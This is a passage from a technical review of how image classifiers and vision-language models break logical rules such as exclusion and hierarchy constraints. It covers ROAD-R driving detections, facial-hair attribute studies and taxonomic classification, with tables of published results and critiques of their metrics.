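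Packo gives an example in which a model labels a cyclist as "pedestrian", "cyclist", "move towards" and "push object". In ROAD-R, a cyclist cannot be a pedestrian or push an object, so the solver can remove either "cyclist" or both "pedestrian" and "push object". The box also needs a location, but the penalty for this is the same either way. Packo tried two more kinds of penalty, which use only the model's scores.

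| Cost of each label | Cost of removing "cyclist" | Cost of removing the other two | Remaining agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | pedestrian |
| average precision | 0.71 | 0.75 | pedestrian |
| average precision × confidence | 0.56 | 0.42 | cyclist |
| confidence | 0.79 | 1.08 | pedestrian |
| −1 / ln(confidence) | 4.24 | 3.25 | cyclist |

All five results satisfy the rules, but three relabel the cyclist as a pedestrian. The last formula gives the right agent here because its penalty rises steeply as the confidence approaches 1, so one very confident label can outweigh two doubtful ones.

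Corrections can also produce absurd results when labels are missing. For the pedestrian labelled only "move away", both versions based on average precision added "emergency vehicle" and "parking". The model's average precision for these two labels was 0% and 0.03%, so adding them carried almost no penalty. The version based on confidence alone gave the correct answer, a pedestrian on the left pavement, because "pedestrian" was the agent label closest to the threshold.

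Corrected predictions are guaranteed to satisfy the rules only at the threshold the solver used. Suppose a traffic light scores 0.81 for red and 0.57 for green, and the solver removes green at a threshold of 0.5 by lowering its score to 0.499. If a user later lowers the threshold to 0.4, both colours will be predicted again.

Another way to guarantee compliance is to build the rules into the network's design. One network from 2021 does this, but it requires each rule to contain at least one positive label, so it cannot handle ROAD-R's 214 exclusion rules, which contain only negated labels.

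### What f-mAP registers

The table gives f-mAP at 50% overlap for the original models, the Łukasiewicz penalty, two kinds of correction, and the penalty combined with a correction. "Weighted flips" weights each flip by average precision times confidence.

| Model | Original | Penalty | Fewest flips | Weighted flips | Penalty and weighted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 27.86 |
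| I3D | 30.12 | 31.03 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 31.63 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.47 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.56 |

At least 92% of RCGRU's predictions broke a rule before correction, and none did after correction with weighted flips. Yet f-mAP stayed at 30.78, so the score alone does not distinguish the two outputs. On average over the six models, correction with weighted flips raised f-mAP by 0.07 points, and correction with the fewest flips lowered it by 0.26.

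The combined method gave RCGRU the best score of any model, 31.81, with no violations. Giunchiglia and colleagues conclude that developers can have both better performance and full compliance. For RCGRU, though, almost all of the improvement in score came from the penalty, which added 1.00 point without significantly reducing violations. The correction removed every violation and added 0.03 points.

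These scores are also somewhat optimistic because the team reports each correction at the best of the nine thresholds. In Packo's test, the original model had an f-mAP of 33.03. Depending on the threshold, weighted flips scored between 31.46 and 32.87, and the fewest flips scored between 27.75 and 32.69. Of Packo's corrections to this model, only those using the logarithmic formula improved on the original, with a best score of 33.10.

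f-mAP changes so little partly because it depends only on rankings. Lowering a light's green score from 0.57 to 0.499 affects it only if another box has a green score between these two values.

The choice of costs also means that some mistakes barely affect f-mAP, which is the mean over 41 labels. A label with an average precision of 0% cannot get worse. No matter how many boxes the correction relabelled as emergency vehicles in parking areas, those two labels could lower Packo's f-mAP by less than 0.001 points. A person looking at the output would notice the extra emergency vehicles immediately.

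The version that makes the fewest flips may do worse because of how it treats empty boxes. Adding one of the two traffic-light labels makes an empty box admissible in a single flip, because a traffic light is an agent that needs no location and no rule requires it to have a colour. Any other agent would also need an action and a location, which makes three flips in total. If the team corrected the empty boxes too, this version would have turned every one of them into a traffic light. These false lights would score just above the threshold and rank ahead of real lights that scored below it.

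A system could instead discard boxes without labels, as Packo does when he counts violations. This would remove their violations without adding objects to the scene. The solver is more useful for boxes that already have some labels, because those labels are evidence of what the box shows.

### Later work on ROAD-R

*Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, a follow-up by the ROAD-R team, reduces the memory needed to train with the penalty. With about 67,000 anchors and 243 rules, the program must compute more than 16 million degrees of satisfaction for each frame. The standard method also stores a value for every label in every rule, even though the longest rule has only 15 labels. On a graphics card with 24 GiB of memory, it could handle at most 40 rules. The new method skips the labels that a rule does not mention and can use all 243 rules.

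The study also shows that the penalty can help more when there are fewer labelled videos.

| Share of training labels used | f-mAP without penalty | With Gödel penalty | With Łukasiewicz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 26.24 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 29.13 |
| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 | 34.07 |
| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 | 34.42 |

The Gödel penalty raised f-mAP by almost four points with a fifth of the labels, but lowered it by more than one point with all of them. The rules probably provide information that the model would otherwise have to learn from examples. Higher accuracy here does not imply fewer violations, since the original penalties raised f-mAP without significantly reducing violations.

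The ROAD-R team also held a public challenge in 2023, and Packo describes the methods of three winning teams:

- YQQL used YOLOv8, a newer detector, to find the boxes and their agents. A second network then predicted each agent's actions and locations, and a final step lowered the scores of actions that broke a rule.
- MWIT changed YOLOv8 to output several labels per box and trained it with the rule penalty, including on unlabelled videos.
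- PCIE-LR combined the outputs of six of the original models with those of another detector.

YQQL's design should prevent some violations before any correction. If the detector outputs only boxes with exactly one agent, no box can lack an agent or be both a car and a bus. The second network can still leave out a location or predict two mutually exclusive locations. The rules that account for most of such a system's violations would therefore differ from those for a detector with many empty boxes.

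The 2022 audit shows that all six models could output plain contradictions after training on labels that contained none, and that f-mAP could stay the same when a solver removed every violation. The six networks were introduced between 2017 and 2019. Packo retested one of them, so his result does not show how newer detectors behave either. The original figure of over 90% cannot be applied to a current driving system, because the share of empty boxes depends on how the detector selects its output.

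## Contradictory face attributes

Two studies of face attributes count violations from contradictory labels and from missing labels separately, a breakdown the ROAD-R team did not report. In most of the studies' models, missing labels account for nearly all the violations.

In *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to describe facial hair and baldness. They built the FH37K dataset from 37,565 face images in CelebA and the much larger WebFace260M. FH37K has 22 attributes in five groups.

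| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Beard area | clean-shaven, chin area, side to side, not visible |
| Beard length | 5 o'clock shadow, short, medium, long, not visible |
| Mustache | none, isolated, connected to beard, not visible |
| Sideburns | none, present, connected to beard, not visible |
| Baldness | not bald, top only, sides only, top and sides, not visible |

The classifier scores each attribute separately, so it can label a face "clean-shaven" and also give it a beard length of "short", or it can assign no beard-area label. The training labels contain neither error because the annotators followed the rules.

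### Impossible and incomplete predictions

Wu and colleagues call a prediction impossible if it breaks an exclusion rule or an implication rule. Examples are:

- a clean-shaven face with a short beard
- a beard that covers only the chin but connects to the sideburns
- a head that is bald at the sides but has sideburns
- a mustache that connects to a beard on a face without a beard

A prediction is incomplete and breaks an exhaustiveness rule if it leaves any of the five groups without a label. The published list requires a beard length for every face but forbids one for clean-shaven faces. The paper avoids this conflict by counting "clean-shaven" as a length as well as an area. The rules also allow "not visible" together with another beard area or length, since a hand may hide half of a beard.

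A prediction can be both contradictory and incomplete. For example, a chin beard with no length breaks an implication rule and leaves a group empty. The published counts include each inadmissible prediction in only one category, so a model with many incomplete predictions may have more contradictions than its count of impossible predictions shows. Wu and colleagues therefore warn readers to consider the two counts together.

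### Accuracy with and without the rules

The FH37K study trained ResNet50, a standard image network, with four loss functions:

- The ordinary loss, binary cross-entropy, penalises each wrong label separately.
- Focal loss gives more weight to difficult examples.
- MOON balances the weight of present and absent labels for each attribute.
- The consistency loss adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when exclusive labels occur together or a required label is missing.

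The team measured accuracy on 4,251 test images, first in the usual way and then by counting every label of an inadmissible prediction as wrong. The last column below also uses the second method, but after a correction called label compensation. All models except those marked "from scratch" started from weights trained on ImageNet.

| Training method | Usual accuracy | Inadmissible counted as wrong | The same, after compensation |
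|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, from scratch | 88.82% | 45.10% | 87.47% |
| Ordinary loss | 90.22% | 53.29% | 88.83% |
| MOON | 88.96% | 46.46% | 49.39% |
| Focal loss | 89.84% | 39.96% | 88.10% |
| Consistency loss, from scratch | 88.90% | 27.66% | 87.82% |
| Consistency loss | 90.63% | 42.86% | 89.46% |
| Consistency loss, compensation also in training, from scratch | 89.11% | – | 88.30% |
| Consistency loss, compensation also in training | 90.90% | – | 89.89% |

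The four models without the consistency loss lose 43 percentage points of accuracy on average when inadmissible predictions count as wrong. This drop mostly reflects the violation rate. With the ordinary loss and ImageNet weights, accuracy falls by 36.9 points to 53.3%. An inadmissible prediction can lose credit only for the labels it got right, so at least 36.9% of predictions must be inadmissible. Only admissible predictions count toward the remaining accuracy, so at least 53.3% must be admissible. That model's violation rate on the test set was therefore between 37% and 47%.

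Label compensation fills each empty group with its highest-scoring label. Suppose "clean-shaven" has the highest score in the beard-area group, at 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the group is empty, so compensation selects "clean-shaven". If the model has already predicted a short beard, adding "clean-shaven" turns an incomplete prediction into an impossible one.

Most of the improvement comes from compensation, which raises the ordinary model from 53.29% to 88.83%. The best model also uses the consistency loss and reaches 89.89%. Without compensation, the consistency loss makes the result worse.

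Wu and colleagues say their best model's accuracy falls only from 90.90% to 89.89% when the rules apply, but its accuracy on present attributes rises from 63.30% to 70.23% in the same comparison. Counting more predictions as wrong cannot raise accuracy, so the two figures must come from different outputs, presumably before and after compensation.

### How balanced accuracy changes the comparison

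The best model has an accuracy of 98.57% for "bald, sides only", but it finds none of the test faces with that attribute. Only 161 images in the whole dataset have it. The LogicNet study by Wu and colleagues uses balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on present and absent attributes and so gives more weight to such failures. The table shows balanced accuracy on FH37K for models that started from ImageNet weights, with compensation only at test time.

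| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Inadmissible counted as wrong | The same, after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 79.2% | 48.5% | 80.1% |
| MOON | 86.2% | 40.2% | 42.6% |
| Focal loss | 76.9% | 36.2% | 78.5% |
| Consistency loss | 77.0% | 38.7% | 79.4% |

MOON has the lowest usual accuracy of these four models but the highest balanced accuracy, because it finds 81.75% of the present attributes, compared with 63.73% for the ordinary model. But MOON also predicts many labels that contradict each other, so it loses 46 points when inadmissible predictions count as wrong. Compensation barely helps because it only adds labels.

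### LogicNet

LogicNet is designed to teach a classifier the rules without correcting its output afterwards. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to recognise inconsistent label sets, and penalises the classifier when the discriminator detects one. The discriminator trains on the classifier's own predictions and on correct labels that a program has corrupted, either by adding a contradictory label or by emptying a group. On FH37K, using both sources gave a balanced accuracy of 71.55% under the rules, compared with 65.94% for predictions alone and 65.04% for corrupted labels alone.

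The team tested LogicNet on FH37K, CelebA-logic and FH41K, which adds 3,712 images to FH37K to give rare attributes more examples. For instance, FH41K has 1,316 images with "bald, sides only", up from 161 in FH37K. The scores below are balanced accuracies.

| Test set | LogicNet, usual | LogicNet, inadmissible counted as wrong | Lead over next-best method under the rules | MOON's drop under the rules |
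|---|---|---|---|---|
| FH37K | 83.65% | 71.55% | 13.36 points | 45.96 points |
| FH41K | 85.66% | 74.50% | 9.96 points | 47.43 points |
| CelebA-logic | 82.18% | 79.08% | 1.01 points | 12.37 points |

The drops are smaller on CelebA-logic, probably because its rules do not require a label from each of several groups. On the nine attributes in CelebA-logic's strong rules, LogicNet scores 82.59% under the rules, compared with 80.88% for the consistency loss and 80.61% for the ordinary loss.

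The leads in the table are only over methods that do not correct the output. On FH37K, the ordinary model with compensation reaches 80.1%, compared with 71.55% for LogicNet. Wu and colleagues object that people must design the rules for such corrections. But LogicNet also needs handwritten rules, because the program that corrupts the labels uses them.

The FH37K comparison has other weaknesses. The team copied the older methods' results from the first study, which used a learning rate ten times as high. For the consistency loss, the team also compared the usual score of the model trained with compensation to the rule-checked score of the model trained without it. This makes the drop look about 2.6 points larger than it was for the model trained without compensation.

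### A check on 600,000 unlabelled faces

The team also ran the classifiers on 603,910 unlabelled images from WebFace260M. They had earlier searched 608,184 images and used 4,274 of them in FH37K, which leaves exactly 603,910. The check therefore probably excludes those 4,274 images, but it may include other photographs of the same people.

Wu and colleagues added two methods to this comparison, the semantic loss and the fuzzy penalty from ROAD-R. The violation rate before compensation is the sum of the incomplete and impossible shares.

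| Method | FH37K: incomplete | FH37K: impossible | FH37K: violations after compensation | FH41K: incomplete | FH41K: impossible | FH41K: violations after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 39.9% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| MOON | 5.2% | 51.8% | 54.7% | 5.7% | 53.3% | 56.5% |
| Focal loss | 56.2% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Semantic loss | 30.8% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 7.4% |
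| Fuzzy penalty | 28.4% | 3.9% | 6.5% | 33.6% | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| Consistency loss | 50.9% | 0.05% | 0.9% | 41.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| LogicNet | 23.0% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 22.1% | 2.3% | 3.2% |

With the ordinary loss on FH37K, 97.6% of the violations are incomplete predictions. Because a face needs a label in each of five groups, occasional gaps in each group can make many predictions incomplete. If the model left each group empty about 10% of the time, independently of the others, about 40% of its predictions would be incomplete.

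Compensation removes all 240,761 of this model's incomplete predictions but raises the number of impossible ones from 6,001 to 11,134, an increase equal to only about 2% of the incomplete predictions removed. Compensation is therefore a good way to reduce violations here, although filling a group does not ensure that the new label is correct.

LogicNet has the lowest violation rate before compensation. Its average rate is less than half that of the methods that ignore the rules, but its advantage over the other rule-based methods is smaller (25.5% compared with 39.2% on FH37K). However, it makes 14,660 impossible predictions, compared with 6,001 for the ordinary model. Incomplete predictions may hide some of the ordinary model's contradictions, but even after compensation, LogicNet's violation rate is about twice the ordinary model's. An application that fills empty groups anyway would get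 fewer contradictions from the ordinary model.

### Are rule-based models "afraid" to predict labels?

Wu and colleagues claim that earlier rule-based methods make a model less likely to predict that attributes are present. Most attributes are absent, and most rules concern combinations of present ones, so a model can avoid many violations by predicting fewer attributes as present.

If this were generally true, models trained with these methods should make more incomplete predictions than the ordinary model. With the consistency loss, the incomplete share on FH37K does rise, from 39.9% to 50.9%. The model also finds fewer of the attributes present in the test set (58.15% compared with 63.73%). The loss has no term for empty groups, so predicting fewer labels can reduce the penalty.

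The other results do not support the claim. The semantic loss and the fuzzy penalty produce fewer incomplete predictions than the ordinary loss on both datasets, and the consistency loss does too on FH41K. The most extreme example is a model trained on FH41K with focal loss, which uses no rules. It made no impossible predictions on the unlabelled faces but left at least one group empty in 97.2% of them.

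Among the models trained on CelebA labels, the ordinary model predicted an average of 1.53 of the nine attributes in the strong rules per face. The average was 1.62 for both the semantic loss and LogicNet, 1.76 for the fuzzy penalty and 1.81 for the consistency loss, so none of these methods reduced the number of positive predictions.

Every model except MOON had a violation rate below 2% in the CelebA check. Wu and colleagues discounted this result, partly because the models predicted so few attributes and partly because the images were smaller than those used in training. But predicting few attributes can be correct, since a clean-shaven man may have only two of the nine, "male" and "no beard", and a woman may have only "no beard".

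CelebA's rules also have more exceptions. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) gives the example of young people with grey hair. Its system, which detects unfamiliar images, treats rules as probabilistic instead of rejecting every image that breaks one. A mistaken label also does less damage this way than in a strict check.

### One face in two comparison groups

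Researchers use facial-hair classifiers to sort images before comparing face recognition accuracy across demographic groups. Wu and colleagues point out that a face labelled both "clean-shaven" and "short beard" would belong to two conflicting groups, so researchers would be comparing groups that share some images.

Facial hair differs between populations and affects recognition, so mistakes in sorting images by facial hair can change the result. In one dataset, the confident beard-area predictions of Wu and colleagues' classifier were "clean-shaven" for 75% of images of Asian men and 22% of images of Black men. In another dataset they examined, one recognition system was about three times as likely to mistake two different White men for the same person when both had side-to-side beards as when one had such a beard and the other was clean-shaven.

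Ozturk, Bezold and colleagues (2023), in *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias*, found larger differences. Across facial-hair categories, the highest false match rate was 10.7 times the lowest for African-American faces and 25.9 times the lowest for Caucasian faces. Adjusting the matching threshold to the similarity of the facial hair reduced these ratios to 1.8 and 1.3.

Wu and colleagues do not measure how much contradictory labels change a demographic comparison. The effect could be small for a classifier that gives contradictory labels to 1% of faces, but MOON did so for more than half. Incomplete predictions may also skew the comparison if they are more common in one population, because a face with no predicted beard area belongs to none of the groups.

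Mistakes that break no rule can also skew a comparison. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) describes a test of Microsoft's and Amazon's face services, used in combination, on clean-shaven men. The combination correctly classified 81 of 100 Caucasian men but only 32 of 100 African-American men, and labelled the others as having facial hair. A single yes-or-no label cannot contradict itself, so a rule check would miss this difference.

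### Vision-language models and clothing

Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI. They asked it for the same attributes and told it to consider the logical relationships between them.

| Test images | Balanced accuracy | Inadmissible counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| FH37K | 51.86% | 48.10% |
| FH41K | 51.61% | 49.29% |
| CelebA, 1,000 images | 56.84% | 54.05% |

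GPT-4V did little better than chance on facial hair, since random yes-or-no answers would have a balanced accuracy of 50%. Yet counting predictions that broke a rule as wrong lowered its accuracy on FH37K by only 3.8 points, compared with 12.1 for LogicNet. If GPT-4V's rule-breaking predictions would otherwise have been about as accurate as the rest, about 7% of its predictions broke a rule. GPT-4V may therefore have been more consistent than LogicNet despite being much less accurate. The images were small and the prompt did not define the attributes, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do with better images and instructions.

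Later studies of vision-language models usually score attributes against labels. *FaceBench* (2025), for example, reports accuracies for individual face attributes ranging from 22% for lips to 100% for face masks.

Clothing attributes raise a similar problem when an item is absent. Shukla and Sonalkar (2026), in *Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models*, asked seven models to describe 5,000 fashion images using 18 attributes. For 16 of these, the models could answer "not applicable", such as for the fabric of a coat when no coat was visible. GPT-5 had the highest F1 for this answer, at only 37.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at naming attributes that did apply, with an F1 of 70.8%, but its F1 for "not applicable" was 22.0%.

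Some of these errors may be less serious than they appear from the scores. If the image does not show the person's head, the correct label for "hat" is "not applicable", so a prediction of "no" is an error. Predicting a fabric for a coat that is not there is a clearer mistake. The fabric prediction contradicts the model's other output if the model labels the coat's pattern "not applicable", but not if it predicts a pattern as well. The study does not count these contradictions, so its scores cannot be converted into a violation rate.

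Mitra (2026), in *The MODA General Attribute Suite*, tested a model that first decides which of 15 attributes apply to a garment and then names their values. It got all 15 right for 49.66% of garments. Without the first step, the model gave a value for every attribute, and its F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.27. However, only 33% of the attributes in the test had labels, and the scoring counted any answer for the others as wrong. The model may therefore have learned which attributes the annotators usually left blank, as well as which ones did not apply.

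## Class hierarchies in classifiers and vision-language models

Rules for road scenes and faces take work to write, but a taxonomy already includes its rules. Anything that belongs to a class also belongs to all of that class's ancestors, so a sparrow is a bird and also an animal. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (2020) calls this the hierarchy constraint. It is probably the most common rule set in image classification.

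Many classifiers have one output for each level of the taxonomy, such as a bird's order, family and species. Each output picks exactly one class, so the model cannot leave a level empty or predict two families. This prevents the missing labels behind most of the violations in the face studies. But the outputs can still conflict, for example if one picks "house sparrow" and another picks the finch family. CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, has 13 orders, 38 families and 200 species, which form 98,800 combinations, and only 200 of these are in the taxonomy.

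### Ninety percent at every level

Suppose a classifier labels 100 birds and gets 90 right at each of the three levels. The number it gets right at all three depends on whether its mistakes fall on the same birds.

| The ten mistakes at each level | Right at all three levels | Impossible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| fall on the same ten birds | 90 | 0 to 10 |
| are independent of each other | about 73 | about 18 to 27 |
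| fall on 30 different birds | 70 | 20 to 30 |

If accuracy is 90% at each level, the share of birds classified correctly at every level can therefore be anywhere from 70% to 90%. In general, this share is at most the accuracy at the worst level and at least 100% minus the sum of the error rates across levels.

The last column gives ranges because a mistake does not always break a rule. Predicting the right species with the wrong family always breaks one, but a wrong species can still belong to the right family.

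### What the hierarchy measures count

Here are four possible predictions for a photograph of a house sparrow.

| Order | Family | Species | Levels right | In the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perching birds | Old World sparrows | house sparrow | 3 of 3 | yes |
| perching birds | Old World sparrows | Eurasian tree sparrow | 2 of 3 | yes |
| perching birds | finches | house sparrow | 2 of 3 | no |
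| waterfowl | ducks, geese and swans | mallard | 0 of 3 | yes |

The violation rate for this rule set is the tree-based inconsistency error rate (TICE), the share of images whose predicted path is not in the taxonomy. Here it is one in four.

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification*, use "full-path accuracy" for the share of images classified correctly at every level. Wu, Ho and Vasconcelos (2023), in *ProTeCt*, call the same measure hierarchical consistent accuracy (HCA). It is exact match applied to a taxonomy. The word "consistent" is misleading, because the mallard prediction's labels agree with each other across levels and the prediction still counts as a failure.

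Many studies report HCA and species accuracy but not the violation rate V. The two figures still give limits on it. The upper limit is the earlier one for exact match. The lower limit holds because if the species is right but the image fails HCA, some higher level must be wrong, so the path is impossible:

species accuracy − HCA ≤ V ≤ 1 − HCA

A different measure, from *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), counts a violation whenever a class scores higher than its parent. A threshold between the two scores would then make the model predict the class without its parent. If "sparrow" scores 0.70 and "bird" scores 0.60, the model predicts both at a threshold of 0.5 but only "sparrow" at 0.65. The measure detects problems that a single threshold would miss, but it does not work for models that answer only in words, because it needs scores.

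### Results for classifiers

Park and colleagues compared several classifiers on CUB-200. Their own model, H-CAST, divides the image into small segments to identify the species and merges them into larger ones for the family and order.

| Model | Order | Family | Species | All three right | TICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate networks | 98.50% | 94.84% | 84.78% | 82.30% | 5.76% |
| FGN | 97.05% | 91.44% | 79.29% | 76.08% | 7.73% |
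| HRN | 98.58% | 95.39% | 86.13% | 84.15% | 4.62% |
| H-CAST | 98.65% | 95.12% | 84.86% | 83.28% | 4.12% |
| BioCLIP | – | – | 78.18% | 78.18% | 0% |

BioCLIP, a model trained on pictures of living things, has no violations because the evaluators used it to pick only a species and took the family and order from the taxonomy. It still gets 21.8% of the birds wrong. H-CAST gives 12.6% of the birds a possible but wrong path and 4.1% an impossible one. HRN gets the most birds right at every level, although H-CAST has fewer violations.

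The table above omits the published figures for BioCLIP's order and family accuracy, both 78.18%. They could be right only if BioCLIP also got the family and order wrong for every bird whose species it got wrong, which is very unlikely. Another entry in the published table lists the model Hier-ViT, on a dataset of objects, as right at both levels 72.04% of the time but right at the finer level only 68.39% of the time, which is impossible.

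Violations are more common when there are more classes. On a dataset with 10,000 species, H-CAST's accuracy was 90% for order, 84% for family and 70% for species. It classified 65% of the images correctly at all three levels and predicted an impossible path through the hierarchy for 16%. Hier-ViT predicted an impossible path for 26%.

Park and colleagues suggest that coarse and fine outputs disagree because they rely on different parts of the image. For one photograph, FGN's coarse output was "motor vehicle", based on a bicycle, while its fine output correctly identified a feather boa. The image regions behind the two outputs had an average overlap score of 0.51 when both outputs were right, but 0.25 when only the coarse one was. In a photograph with several objects, conflicting labels may each be true of a different object.

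CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, compares an image with text labels that the user supplies and picks the closest, so the user can ask about any level of a hierarchy. Wu, Ho and Vasconcelos tested it on ImageNet, where the path to a class can have up to 15 levels. CLIP picked the right one of 1,000 classes for 68.36% of images, but it got the class and all its ancestors right for only 3.32% (its HCA). At least 65% of images therefore had a correct class with a wrong ancestor. For one picture of a tiger, it chose "tiger" at the lowest level but "person" rather than "animal" at a higher level. One method of tuning CLIP's text prompt with a few labelled images raised its accuracy to 71.23% but lowered its HCA to 2.99%.

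### Vision-language models, one level at a time

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) tested 15 models, including some related to CLIP, with about a million multiple-choice questions from six taxonomies. Each question covered one level of a taxonomy. A typical one was "Based on taxonomy, what is the order of the bird in this image?" The four options came from the same level, and the three wrong ones were those that SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, rated most similar to the image.

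The table shows results for iNat21-Animal, with 5,388 species and six levels, and for CUB-200, here with four levels. Each value in the "contradicted" columns is the difference used for the lower limit above, divided by species accuracy. This is a conditional violation rate, the share of correct species answers for which the model also gave a wrong answer at a higher level.

| Model | Animals: species right | Animals: all levels right | Animals: contradicted | Birds: species right | Birds: all levels right | Birds: contradicted |
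|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.8% | 43.0% | 33% | 87.3% | 82.0% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.2% | 35.7% | 34% | 75.0% | 66.4% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.7% | 32.4% | 37% | 67.6% | 57.3% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.3% | 19.4% | 53% | 65.5% | 43.8% | 33% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 26.5% | 4.5% | 83% | 44.2% | 11.5% | 74% |
| BioCLIP2 | 95.9% | 41.8% | 56% | 92.9% | 55.8% | 40% |

Average accuracy per level does not show how often a model gets every level right for the same image. On plants, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 72% of the questions correctly across six levels, but got all six right for only 17.7% of images. It got the phylum right for 98.8% of images, every level down to order for 65.3%, and every level down to genus for 35.2%.

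Some of the contradictions come from lucky guesses. With four options, a model that recognises nothing still names a quarter of the species correctly, and it then has to guess again at the next level. If GPT-4o guessed at random whenever it failed to recognise an animal, luck would explain about 19% of its correct species answers. For LLaVA-OV-7B, the figure would be 93%, so its results are weak evidence of how well it connects species and families.

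The design can also force a contradiction. Suppose a model mistakes a sparrow for a finch. If the finch family is not among the four options, the model has to choose a family that contradicts its species answer. The "contradicted" columns avoid this problem, because the correct answer is always available and the correct answers always agree. A plain violation rate on the same test would include the forced cases. Later studies, such as *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026), use the same kind of question.

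The number of violations measured for BioCLIP depends on the procedure. Park and colleagues found none on CUB-200 when they derived the family and order from the predicted species. Tan and colleagues used the same dataset but asked the model about each level separately. Its species accuracy was 82.83% and its HCA was 51.49%, so it contradicted itself on at least 31% of the birds. Where the taxonomy is known, looking up the family from the predicted species is a simple way to avoid contradictions, but a wrong species may then lead to a wrong family that the model would have got right if asked directly.

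The results for manufactured objects are less reliable. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (Li, Zheng and Ling, 2026) criticises one question about a desktop computer for which "machine" was the correct answer and "electronic device" was a wrong one. GPT-4o's answers support this criticism. When Tan and colleagues told GPT-4o in words what the object was, it still got all levels right for only 42% of objects, compared with 97% of animals. The questions probably had more than one defensible answer.

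### Wording and answer format

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's HCA on CUB-200 changed little with the wording of the prompt but a lot with the answer format. Across the different wordings, it was 40.8% with general questions, 43.7% with questions that named the level, and 43.2% when the prompt also told the model to think step by step.

| Format | Species right | All four levels right | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
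| Four options, wrong ones random | 97.2% | 82.3% | 15% |
| Four options, wrong ones similar | 65.5% | 43.8% | 33% |
| The same, with the whole taxonomy in the prompt | 52.7% | 32.5% | 38% |
| A yes-or-no question for each option | 51.7% | 16.2% | 69% |
| No options | 22.0% | 9.4% | 57% |

These results all come from one model on one set of birds. In the yes-or-no version, the team counted a level as wrong unless exactly one of the four options got a "yes", so the 69% includes levels where the model accepted several options or none. An HCA score therefore means little unless the answer format is reported with it.

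The effect of question format also differs between models. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), Phi-3.5-Vision scored 0.716 on multiple-choice questions and 0.177 on open ones, while Llama-3.2-Vision scored 0.859 and 0.624. The open questions asked for more specific names, so format may not explain the whole gap between each model's two scores.

### Where the fault lies

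An open-source vision-language model usually has an image encoder that turns the picture into vectors, a projector that converts these vectors into a form the language model can use, and a language model that writes the answer. Tan and colleagues attribute the errors to the language model.

To test the encoder, simple linear classifiers were trained on the vectors inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one for each level of the hierarchy. They beat the full model on both species accuracy and HCA. On plants, they picked the right species out of 4,271 about 65% of the time, while the full model was right 42% of the time with only four options. Results were about the same whether the vectors came from the encoder, the projector or the last layer of the language model, so the image information was still present in the last layer. However, the classifiers learned from thousands of labelled images of these species,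 so the comparison does not show that the full model had enough examples to learn the names.

The team tested the language model by replacing each image with the species name and asking the same questions. The table compares how often a model got at least one level wrong when given the name and when it had recognised the species in an image.

| Model | Animals: name given | Animals: species recognised | Birds: name given | Birds: species recognised |
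|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 88% | 83% | 67% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48% | 53% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 17% | 34% | 7% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 33% | 1% | 6% |

The rates are similar for the two small models, so problems with the taxonomy in text could explain nearly all of their contradictions. Those problems could explain only about half of the contradictions for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and very few for GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues also treat GPT-4o as an exception, but they could not examine its internal vectors, and they used a newer version of GPT-4o for the text questions than for the images.

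As further evidence, the team reports that models' text and image scores are strongly correlated across taxonomies, with coefficients of 0.86 to 0.91 for the four open-source models they first compared. Each coefficient seems to come from only five taxonomies, and with five points, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.99. The scores may also be correlated because some taxonomies are harder in both text and image form.

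The model seems to contain the taxonomy but often fails to use it in its answers, so "lack of knowledge" may also be the wrong description of the problem. Linear classifiers trained on the language model's vectors for species names recovered the higher levels of the taxonomy almost perfectly, even for species not in their training data. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing language models' answers to text questions before and after training with images. The training often improved the answers, but the taxonomic knowledge itself stayed much the same.

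Other researchers look at the connection between the image and the language model:

- *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) attributes poor recognition of fine categories to the joint training of the projector and language model. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's training examples for this stage concerned specific dog breeds.
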